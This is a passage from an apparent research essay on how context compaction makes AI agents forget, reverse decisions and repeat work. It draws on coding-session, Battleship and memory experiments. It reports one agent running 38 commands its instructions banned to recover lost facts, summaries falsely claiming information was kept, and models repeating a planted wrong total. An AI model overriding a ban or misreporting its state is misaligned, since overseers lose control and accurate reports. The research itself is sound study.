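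| Had the record but didn't use it | common | common | rare | rare | Move the record to the end of the context |
| Unstable ranking | common | common | common | common | See whether the agent pays to switch back |
| Indifference | rare | about half | rare | rare | Add a small bonus to one option |
| Random variation | occasional | occasional | occasional | occasional | Compare with identical reruns |

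Indifference and a forgotten choice look almost the same in the four conditions, so the bonus is needed to tell them apart. With the cut record, an indifferent agent will take whichever option carries the bonus, while an agent with a clear favourite will stay with it. If the agent still splits its choices after the bonus is added, it may be unable to compare the options, like the agent with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album.

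An agent that never made a choice can also seem to keep changing its mind. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, told two open models to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". When asked later what they had chosen, the models gave answers that were spread across the ten options and changed from one question to the next. But every run had the same text up to the first question, so no run could have contained its own choice for the model to remember. After Shkolnikov put one of a model's sampled answers into its context, the model's later preference followed that answer about 99% of the time.

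An agent that reverses its choice in all four conditions may have an unstable ranking, or it may have reread its reasons and found a mistake in them. To tell which, the experimenter should let the run continue, because a correction happens once, whereas an agent with a circular ranking may keep paying to switch until it is back to its original option.

None of these patterns shows whether the reversal was reasonable. An agent that forgot its choice may still have done worse than it would have by following the best plan possible with its memory.

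### A coding session restarted before compaction

Woolford and Suzuki's session with the copying problem came from a tool that generates coding sessions in bulk. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B was building a small project for a user played by Claude Sonnet. The user complained that text copied with the mouse from Pi, the harness, had broken lines and stray spaces, and asked for a normal Pi extension to fix it. The agent investigated for 333 log entries and decided, in its reasoning, to have the extension intercept Pi's own copy function.

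Pi then compacted the context for the first time, before the agent had written any of the extension. Afterwards the agent built a workaround and told the user that mouse copying couldn't be intercepted. When the user objected, the agent found its original approach again.

Woolford and Suzuki saved the session, the files and the terminal log at entry 333, and continued from there with different compaction methods. Pi's default method has the model write a summary without seeing its earlier reasoning. The other two methods are mechanical, meaning that they shorten the log by fixed rules without calling a model:

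- pi-vcc, a popular add-on, keeps the start of the user's request, lists of files, a few commands and a recent stretch of the session. Its search tool can't reach the agent's reasoning.
- TC (transparent-compact-pi), which Woolford designed, keeps every user message and all the agent's visible prose word for word. It shortens tool calls and drops their outputs and the reasoning. It also tells the agent what is missing and provides a tool that can search the whole session, including the reasoning.

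A run counted as keeping the approach if the code the agent had committed by the end of its turn intercepted Pi's own mouse copying. A separate "clean copy" command didn't count, even if it was a sensible design. Three fresh instances of Claude Opus scored each run from its code and final message, without knowing which method the run had used, and they agreed every time. Four other models later scored the same material. Three each agreed with Opus on at least 301 of 305 cases, while the fourth agreed on only 237, mainly because it didn't look for the code in hidden folders.

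| Model | Record | Runs that kept the approach | Share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Nothing removed | 15 of 15 | 100% (80–100%) |
| Qwen | TC | 24 of 35 | 69% (52–81%) |
| Qwen | TC without guidance | 20 of 35 | 57% (41–72%) |
| Qwen | TC without access to reasoning | 40 of 70 | 57% (45–68%) |
| Qwen | Default summary | 13 of 35 | 37% (23–54%) |
| Qwen | pi-vcc | 12 of 35 | 34% (21–51%) |
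| GPT-6.1 Terra | TC without access to reasoning | 14 of 20 | 70% (48–85%) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Default summary | 0 of 20 | 0% (0–16%) |

Woolford and Suzuki registered their comparisons in advance and mostly used Boschloo's exact test, which compares two proportions and suits small samples. The agent kept its approach more often with TC than with pi-vcc (p = 0.0028) or the default summary (p = 0.0052). It also did better with nothing removed than with pi-vcc or the default summary (p < 0.00001 for each).

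Two further experiments each removed one part of TC. Without the guidance about what was missing, the agent kept its approach in 20 of 35 runs instead of 24. The drop could be chance (p = 0.18), though the test could have detected only a large effect. The guidance did change how agents used the search tool, since some agents with the full version of TC asked about the design or earlier decisions and none did without the guidance.

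In the other experiment, the search tool could no longer return the agent's reasoning, the only place it had spelled out its decision. The agent still kept the approach in 40 of 70 runs, compared with 25 of 70 for pi-vcc and the default summary combined (p = 0.0061). It could do this because the decision had left traces. Just after deciding, the agent had written in its visible text that it would check how extensions connect to the object that runs Pi's terminal interface. It kept the approach in 21 of the 28 runs in which it later quoted or paraphrased that sentence, and in 19 of the other 42. To test what an agent does without access to its earlier choice, an experimenter has to remove such traces as well.

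GPT-6.1 Terra, a model that OpenAI hosts, continued from the same point, with Qwen's session as its history. The gap between the two methods was even wider than for Qwen (p = 0.0000004). In all 20 of its default summaries, Terra presented the session as a finished investigation, and in 16 it concluded that there was no supported way to intercept the copying.

### Why the agent changed course

Qwen reversed its decision in 22 of 35 runs with the default summary and in none of the 15 runs with the whole record. Forgetting would produce this pattern. If Qwen's ranking had been unstable, some of the full-record runs should have shown reversals too, although 15 runs can't rule out a reversal rate of up to about 20%.

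Woolford and Suzuki could also read Qwen's reasoning to see why each run had changed course. Across all compaction methods, Qwen failed to keep the approach in 101 runs, and in 65 of those it had come to think that an extension couldn't intercept Pi's copying. This was false, and the agent had already resolved that doubt before compaction. An agent that prefers to intercept the copying but thinks it can't will build something else even though its ranking hasn't changed.

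In another 24 runs, the agent thought that interception would be fragile, or it wanted to stay within Pi's public interface. These reasons sound more like preferences, so these cases look more like a changed ranking. But agents with the full record raised similar doubts in six of 15 runs, and each time they settled on interception, usually within an entry or two. An agent could easily come up with the doubts again by reading the code, but compaction had removed its answers to them.

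Woolford and Suzuki did not run the choice-only or choice-and-reasons conditions, but six runs with TC came close because the search tool returned the agent's earlier plan. Five of these agents adopted it immediately and kept the approach. The sixth had already reread the code without the plan in mind and chosen a different approach. Because these agents had searched for their earlier work, they may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

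A proper test would compare two sets of runs. The first would add "Decided to wrap Pi's copy function" to the default summary. The second would add the same sentence and the reason for the decision, which is that Pi gives extensions access to the object that contains the function. At about 40 minutes a run, 70 runs (35 per set) would take roughly two days on one machine.

### How far the result reaches

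Woolford and Suzuki studied a single session, chosen because the agent had reversed itself in it, so their rates don't show how often compaction causes reversals in general. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports tests of three models on three sets of long tasks. For the two models with million-token windows, compacting at a lower threshold had no measurable effect on task performance, and no method did better than the default summary. But an agent can reverse a decision or lose an instruction and still score well. On one of the three sets, the first summary dropped about a third of the rules against cheating.

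The full-record runs needed a larger context window, so Woolford and Suzuki used a more heavily compressed version of Qwen that would fit on their hardware. When they ran TC ten times in that configuration, the agent kept its approach in seven, about the same rate as before. The change of configuration therefore probably doesn't explain the 15 out of 15.

Woolford designed TC, which is also a reason for some caution about its advantage, although blind scoring and advance registration left less room for bias. The case for forgetting rests on the difference between the full record and the default summary, so it doesn't depend on TC.

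Terra was not tested with the full record, so some of its 20 reversals could reflect a different preference among designs. However, it kept the approach in 14 of 20 runs with TC.

### An agent may simply go along with its record

The main objection to the procedure is that an agent shown its earlier choice may go along with it, whatever it was. Qwen might have kept its approach all 15 times just because it could see that it had chosen that approach before.

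Models tend to stick to answers they can see they have given. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a given city, then asked for a final answer with the first one either visible or replaced by "xx". In most conditions the model also saw advice that supposedly came from another model. It changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When it could see its first answer and got no advice, it never changed it. The condition with the first answer hidden and no advice served as the baseline for random variation in the model's answers.

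The effect disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the first answer had come from a different model. Gemma then changed the answer about a third of the time, whether or not the answer was visible. It seemed to be sticking to its own answer rather than to any answer it saw.

The influence of an earlier answer on a later one is hard to predict. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, inserted "Yes" or "No" as a model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked a different question about the same thing. In the smallest Qwen3 model, an inserted "Yes" made "Yes" more likely for every pair of questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, it did so for only 19% of pairs and usually made "Yes" less likely. Changing one Qwen model's standing instructions raised the share from 12% to 81%. An experimenter therefore can't correct for this influence with a figure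 from another model or another prompt.

If restoring the record stops the reversals, then losing the record caused them, even if the agent merely copies what it reads. But an agent that would copy any record may have no settled ranking, so its consistent choices with the full record can't show that its preferences are coherent.

Going along with an earlier choice can also be reasonable for an agent that has forgotten its reasons. That justification applied much less to Gemma, because it faced the same question with the same knowledge both times. Yet seeing its earlier answer made it overconfident even when it got no new information.

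### Planting the opposite choice

To find out whether an agent is going along, the experimenter can give it a false record. The line "Chose library A" becomes "Chose library B", in the same place and the same form, and the experimenter removes any traces of the real choice. Let *a* be the share of runs that end with A when the record shows A, and *b* the share that end with A when the record shows B. The difference

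*a* − *b*

measures how much the record moves the agent, while the average

(*a* + *b*)/2

shows how often it picks A when the two records are equally common. If *a* is 95% and *b* is 5%, the agent follows whatever it reads, and the average of 50% gives no sign that it prefers either option. If *b* is 85% instead, the record makes a difference of only 10 points and the agent clearly favours A.

Kumaran and colleagues ran a control of this kind by asking a model an easy question, which of two numbers was even. When the model saw its own correct answer, it kept it 91.2% of the time. When they replaced that answer with the wrong one, it switched back to the correct one 74.5% of the time. Both figures are averages over different kinds of advice. Showing the wrong answer therefore lowered accuracy by about 17 points, and the model chose correctly 83% of the time on average across the two conditions.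 It was clearly judging the numbers, though it kept the wrong answer in about a quarter of the cases where it was shown one.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested false attributions on 15 models. Each model picked the better of two AI-written responses, and Wu then calmly referred to the other one as the model's choice. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33% of the time. The models could still see their real choice, so this test is easier than the control for a forgetful agent. When Wu removed the reasoning and left only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models hardly ever accepted the false attribution, with or without the reasoning.

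Models were also more likely to accept it when their original preference was weak. The control therefore matters most for close decisions, which are also the ones an agent is most likely to reverse.

A planted record should be worded neutrally. When Wu described the choice correctly but pressed the models to change it, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. In a similar task, Wu showed 50 people the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they missed the swap in 91% of trials.

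The experimenter should also check whether the agent noticed the false record, since an agent that suspects tampering may behave differently. The scoring scheme in *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) would be easy to adapt. The benchmark secretly replaces a word in a model's own reply, and judges then record separately whether the model remarks on the oddity, still answers correctly, becomes incoherent, or says that someone swapped the word.

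Another variation is to tell the agent that a different agent made the choice it actually made. If the agent keeps the choice only when it believes the choice was its own, it is probably being consistent for the sake of consistency.

In the coding session, a false record would state that the agent had decided to build a separate copy command. Pi's default summaries resembled an accidental version of this, since most of them wrongly described the original approach as impossible. With Qwen, there was no clear link between the summary's description of the approach and whether the run kept it, so Qwen's choices did not simply follow the summary. But a claim that an approach is impossible differs from a record of having decided against it, and no Terra run with a default summary returned to the original approach.

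A false record will also mislead an agent that sensibly trusts its earlier self and can't check the facts. The control is useful only if the agent can judge the options for itself, as Qwen could by reading Pi's source code. If Qwen had followed a false record even after reading the code, its result of 15 out of 15 would be weak evidence that it ranked interception first.

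## How often agents repeat work when the record is gone

Woolford and Suzuki restarted a single session many times, while other researchers have counted repeats across many separate runs. A forgetful agent will repeat itself even when it follows the best plan its memory allows, so these counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many repeats that plan would produce and how often the same agent repeats itself with its record intact.

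### Battleship without a list of shots

In Battleship, a player fires at squares on a grid to find hidden ships. Firing at the same square twice gains nothing, so a repeat can't be a sensible double-check, unlike rerunning an unreliable test. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) had three models each play eight games with a memory that kept their earlier shots and eight with a memory that dropped them.

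| Model | Shots in memory | Repeated shots | Turns with an admission of doubt | Different squares per game | Hits per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Kept | 0.5% | 0% | 26.2 | 6.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Dropped | 91% | 0% | 2.8 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kept | 0.5% | 5% | 26.0 | 7.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Dropped | 77% | 0% | 6.9 | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Kept | 29% | 9% | 18.5 | 2.75 |
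| Llama 3.1 8B | Dropped | 42% | 3% | 16.5 | 2.60 |

A player with no list of shots can't avoid every repeat. Its best plan is much like that of the agent searching for a file without a list, which is to spread its attempts at random. The results imply about 30 shots a game on a board of at least 27 squares. On a board of *n* squares, 30 random shots reach

*n*(1 − (1 − 1/*n*)³⁰)

different squares on average. For 27 squares that is about 18, so 39% of the shots are repeats. A bigger board would leave more room, and on a ten-by-ten grid only 13% would be repeats.

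Opus and Sonnet therefore repeated themselves at least twice as often as a player who fired at random. Eight games is a small sample, but a random player would almost never fire at only three different squares in 30 shots, so bad luck can't explain Opus's result.

A more likely explanation is that the Claude models played almost deterministically, as Kwon notes, so they fired at much the same square each time they received much the same text. That square may have been an excellent opening shot, but repeating it every time was a bad plan, as with the deterministic coding agent that gets stuck in a loop. A model that realised it should fire at random would also need a source of randomness, such as a random number tool.

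Llama came closest to the random rate and scored nearly as many hits without its list as with it. It wasted 42% of its shots without the list, but it also wasted 29% with it, so losing the list accounts for only 13 percentage points. Kwon suggests that stronger models may do worse than weak ones when they have nothing left to work from, but calls this tentative because Llama's play was also more random to begin with.

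### When a wrong note is worse than none

Kwon mainly asks whether a model can still correct a mistake after compaction. In one test, a model added up a bill for seven notebooks at $4 and nine pens at $2. A false note gave the pens subtotal as $27, so the model got $55 instead of $46. Kwon then opened a new session, gave the model a short memory of the old one, and told it that the pens subtotal was wrong.

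Over many bills of this kind, Llama found the right total 99% of the time and Grok 4.3 every time when the memory listed the purchases. Neither model ever found it when the memory held only the wrong total, because there were no purchases to add up. Both models always declined to answer when the memory was empty, but with the wrong total in memory, Llama gave a wrong answer 17% of the time and Grok 57%. All of Grok's wrong answers repeated the total in memory.

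Among six other models, DeepSeek's chat model gave a wrong answer 86% of the time when its memory held the wrong total and 3% of the time when its memory was empty. A small Qwen model did so 93% and 54% of the time. The other four, from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined to answer in both conditions. When Kwon required them to enter a number, as many software tools do, Sonnet returned the old total every time, Opus 85% of the time and GPT-5.4 72%. With an empty memory, none of their forced guesses matched that total.

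Returning the old total isn't a reasonable response to lost information. The model has just learned that part of the sum is wrong, which all but rules the total out. If only an exact answer counts, a model that must name a number would do better with almost any other plausible figure. (The old total may still be useful as a rough estimate, as Kwon allows.)

These rates come from mistakes that Kwon planted, and the rates may be lower in ordinary use. When Llama made its own arithmetic mistakes, it declined to answer in all ten cases. But the problem also occurs when a model writes the notes. In another test, Llama summarised sessions of about 25 turns without knowing which detail would matter. GPT-4o-mini repeated the wrong value in up to 39% of trials when working from those summaries, and never did so with an empty memory.

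The memory that worked best stored the facts behind the sum, so the model had to redo it. This took no more space than storing the total, and Kwon checked that padding the wrong total with extra text didn't help. If an agent has room for either a conclusion or the short list of facts behind it, it has to keep the facts and repeat the calculation to be able to correct the conclusion.

### Reading the same files again

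Coding agents face a similar choice between trusting a summary and going back to the source. Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFFCOMPACTION*, counted how often an agent reopened files it had already read. The agent, built on Kimi K2.7, was fixing bugs from real software projects in a test set called SWE-bench Verified. With its whole history in context, it made 10.90 such re-reads per task. Each of four compaction methods, which kept the context to about 16,000 tokens, raised the number:

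| Method | Extra re-reads per task | Tasks solved, Kimi K2.7 | Tasks solved, GLM 5.2 | Cost per task, Kimi K2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 2.35 | 70.3% | 70.3% | $0.18 |
| Dropping the oldest turns | 3.80 | 72.8% | 72.9% | $0.26 |
| Masking, with summaries when needed | 4.68 | 71.0% | 72.7% | $0.20 |
| CliffCompaction | 5.04 | 71.3% | 72.6% | $0.19 |

Nguyen and colleagues designed CliffCompaction, which shortens an agent's record by cutting text, never by rewriting it. It deletes long tool results, cuts tool calls and reasoning down to their opening words, and keeps the latest turns. Each compaction discards whatever was left from the previous one. The agent can see that it once opened a file and that the contents are missing, so it opens the file again if it needs them.

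A summary fills the same gap with a plausible description. Nguyen and colleagues think the agent treats this description as enough and so is less likely to go back to the file. Agents with summaries also opened 0.68 fewer new files per task than agents with the full history, an effect no other method had. The summaries seem to have made the agent less likely to open files at all, including ones it had not yet read.

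More repetition can be better here because rereading a file does no harm and costs very little. Runs with CliffCompaction cost about a cent more than runs with summaries, despite having more than twice as many extra re-reads. Under the general rule for repeats, an agent should therefore reread whenever there is a modest chance that the missing text matters, though the same habit would do serious harm with the invoice.

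The success rates give this argument only mild support. Agents with summaries solved the fewest tasks with both models, but the gaps were 2.6 points at most, and some scores varied by about two points between runs. Dropping the oldest turns gave the highest scores and led to fewer re-reads than CliffCompaction. On a much longer job, writing faster programs for graphics chips, the agent made 102.7 reads per problem with CliffCompaction and 91.8 with summaries. With CliffCompaction, it wrote fewer candidate programs but ended up with slightly faster ones, at 3.58 times the speed of the standard version compared with 3.47 with summaries.

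The 10.90 re-reads with nothing removed matter as much as the increases. Compaction accounts for only about a third of all re-reads even under CliffCompaction, and for less than a fifth under summaries. Some of the rest are surely sensible, since a file the agent has edited is worth reading again.

In *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) separated re-reads by whether a compaction had occurred since the agent last read the content. Claude Sonnet 5 added a feature to Apache Camel, a large open-source project, in nine runs that each included at least one compaction. Across these runs, it reread material 61 times. In 24 of those cases (39%), it had last read the content before a compaction. These 24 re-reads look like a reasonable response to forgetting, and they used about 78,000 tokens. The other 37 were of content the agent had read since the last compaction, which should still have been in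 its context.

A few more runs could change the 39% figure a good deal, however, because three runs produced 55 of the 61 re-reads. Four runs produced none, so compaction evidently doesn't force an agent to re-read.

#### Redoing finished work

Reopening a file is a mild form of repeated work. In *CompAct-Bench*, twelve models each condensed interrupted runs to about a tenth of their length, and an agent then tried to finish the tasks from the summaries. The agent had solved all of these tasks in three earlier attempts, but with the summaries it succeeded only 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% with those from the best summariser, Claude Opus 5.

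Among the failed runs, the agent was 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work if its summary had left out something critical, and 13.8 points more likely if the summary didn't accurately show how far the agent had got. Many of these repeats may have been sensible, but the agent was allowed only as many actions as the original run had used from that point on, so a few repeats could make it run out. A higher limit would probably have let some of those runs succeed, though more slowly.

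How much the agent needed to repeat also depended on what its earlier work had left behind. In coding tasks interrupted three quarters of the way through, an agent with no record succeeded 71.9% of the time if its edits were kept and 15.6% of the time if they were lost too. Web searches leave no such trace. Success on search tasks fell from 52.9% after an early interruption to 34.6% after a late one, because by then the agent had more evidence to lose. A coding agent should therefore look at the files before it redoes an edit, though an agent that has lost a search result may have to search again.

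### Repeats with the record still there

Some agents repeat themselves even when the record is intact, as in Kausik and colleagues' searches. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 1,514 tasks that involved answering a question by searching files, databases, documents and sometimes the web. The agent kept its whole history in some runs and in others worked from a short memory that it rewrote after every step. This memory listed the agent's goal, what it had done, the values it had found with the evidence for them, and what remained unresolved.

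The short memory made identical repeats more common in every group of models compared. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash repeated an identical action in 28–29% of their runs even with the full history. A second identical call can be a fair retry after an error, so these weren't all mistakes. Still, both models also gave up in about 15% of runs, reporting no relevant data, although at least one stronger model solved 80% of the tasks they abandoned. Together with Llama's wasted shots in Battleship, this suggests that weaker models often fail to use a record they have.

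One run with GPT-5.5 is harder to explain. The question was which of four stock exchanges had the highest average market value among mining firms. With its full history, the model answered in five to seven calls. With the short memory, it recorded the same answer by the ninth call but then took about 300 more actions "verifying" it.

With its full history, GPT-5.5 answered without using any tools on 54% of all tasks. It is therefore unlikely to have made 300 checks merely because it lost nothing by checking.

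Distrust is more plausible. The model found a value in its memory but couldn't see the work behind it, and Kwon's experiments show why some suspicion of such values is healthy. Distrust would justify a check or two. Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a check catches four errors in five and never rejects a right answer. The chance of error falls to about 2.2% after one successful check and about 0.4% after two, so a third check would add very little.

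That calculation assumes that the agent remembers the checks. If it remembers the answer but not that it has checked it, the chance of error looks like 10% every time, so the 300th check seems as worthwhile as the first and the agent may keep checking. Its best plan would be to check once and write down that it did or, if it couldn't, to stop with some probability after each check so that it would eventually finish.

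The memory was supposed to include a list of what the agent had done, so GPT-5.5 may have had a note of its checks and ignored it. An experimenter could test this by adding the line "checked twice, same result" to the memory. If the model then stopped checking, it had probably forgotten the earlier checks. If it continued, the experimenter could charge it for each call. A model that is indifferent to repeating the check should stop as soon as calls cost something, while one that treats its notes as unreliable should continue until the price exceeds the value it places on a check. A model that overlooks the line might continue whatever the price.

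Some agents don't look at their records. In one of Saha's runs, Sonnet 5 had a searchable store of four notes about the code it was working on, with tools for reading them and instructions to use them, but it made no memory calls in 114 turns. In two other runs, the harness automatically put notes from the same store into the context, and the agent soon looked up more of them. Looking up a note takes so little effort that it is usually worthwhile, but not doing so did little harm here. The agent still finished the feature, and the other two runs took 95 and 102 turns.

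### Whether agents know that they have forgotten

An agent can allow for forgetting only if it has some sign that it has forgotten. In Battleship without a list of shots, neither Claude model used any of the phrases Kwon searched for, such as ones saying that it couldn't recall where it had fired. Whether this was overconfidence depends on what the models could see. If the prompt looked like the start of a game, they had no reason to think there was anything to recall. The same two models readily declined to answer a question about an earlier bill when their memory was empty, because the question itself showed that something was missing.

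Another of Kwon's tests shows that to avoid treating an incomplete record as complete, a model needs both a sign that items are missing and the ability to act on it. The memory held a list of purchases that was too long to fit and had lost its last items. Opus added up what remained and gave the partial total without any warning in all 96 trials. When Kwon added a line stating how many of the original items had survived, Opus pointed out the gap or declined to answer in 94 of 96 trials. Llama did so in only six, and in 62 it still gave the partial total as if it were complete.

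Summaries can also wrongly indicate that information has been kept. Saha gave Claude Haiku 4.5 an audit of 64 files in sixteen phases and forced it through more than a hundred compactions. At the start, the agent saw ten invented facts, such as a code for freezing changes to the software, in a file that the harness then deleted. In a short trial run, the first summary included the claim "Maintained all 10 DECAY-FACTS" but none of the facts, so an agent that believed the claim would have had no reason to look for them.

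In the full run, 106 of 108 summaries contained none of the ten facts. When the final phase required them, the agent evidently detected that it no longer had them. It ran 38 commands to search the harness's saved session files and recovered all ten, although the instructions for every phase banned such commands.

In a second run, the harness restored the ten facts after every compaction but not the state of the audit. The agent skipped two phases, invented a numbering scheme that reached "Phase 52: Files 203–206", and audited finished files again. It carried the false scheme from one context to the next in its summaries. It also searched its old transcripts 37 times for a task specification that had never existed, so it seems to have noticed that something was missing without knowing what. Repeating the audits made sense if the scheme was right, but the agent could have discovered that it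 was wrong by counting the files. These single runs with a small model show that such errors can happen under extreme compaction, but not how often they do.

#### Putting a model in the driver's place

The absent-minded driver's problem could provide a more direct test. Asking a model to solve it on paper would partly measure whether the model had met the answer in training. An experimenter could instead send the model the same description of an intersection many times, each in a fresh context, and count how often it continues. Changing the payoffs would help to expose a memorised answer. If getting home is worth *H*, with *H* at least 2 and the other payoffs unchanged, the best plan is to continue with probability

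*H*/(2(*H* − 1)).

The best probability of continuing is 75% when *H* is 3 and 60% when *H* is 6. A model that had only learned the usual answer would continue about 67% of the time in both cases. Battleship without a list of past shots tests something similar, because good play there also requires an agent to vary its choice when it can't tell one turn from another. Opus and Sonnet played it more like drivers with a pure plan, who make the same choice every time.

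The experimenter could also ask the model, in a separate call, how likely it is to be at the first intersection, and compare its answer with its choices. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) used this kind of design in five small games with hidden information, including two simple forms of poker. Three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters chose an action, then stated their beliefs about what the opponent was hiding in a separate call.

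Without memory, the models chose an action that was best given their stated beliefs 39–53% of the time, compared with 36–38% for random choice. They also varied their play too little. With sampling set to always pick the likeliest output, Kingston and colleagues could tell whether actions responded to the situation in 46 combinations of model, game and opponent. Actions never responded in 16 of these. Adding a little randomness to the sampling reduced that number to five, but the models' actions still didn't match their stated beliefs well.

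The hidden information in these games concerned an opponent rather than the model's own past, and leading models are far larger than the ones in the study. Still, the result is a reason for caution about how models would handle the absent-minded driver problem. A model might correctly say that it is probably at the first intersection and then choose without taking that into account.
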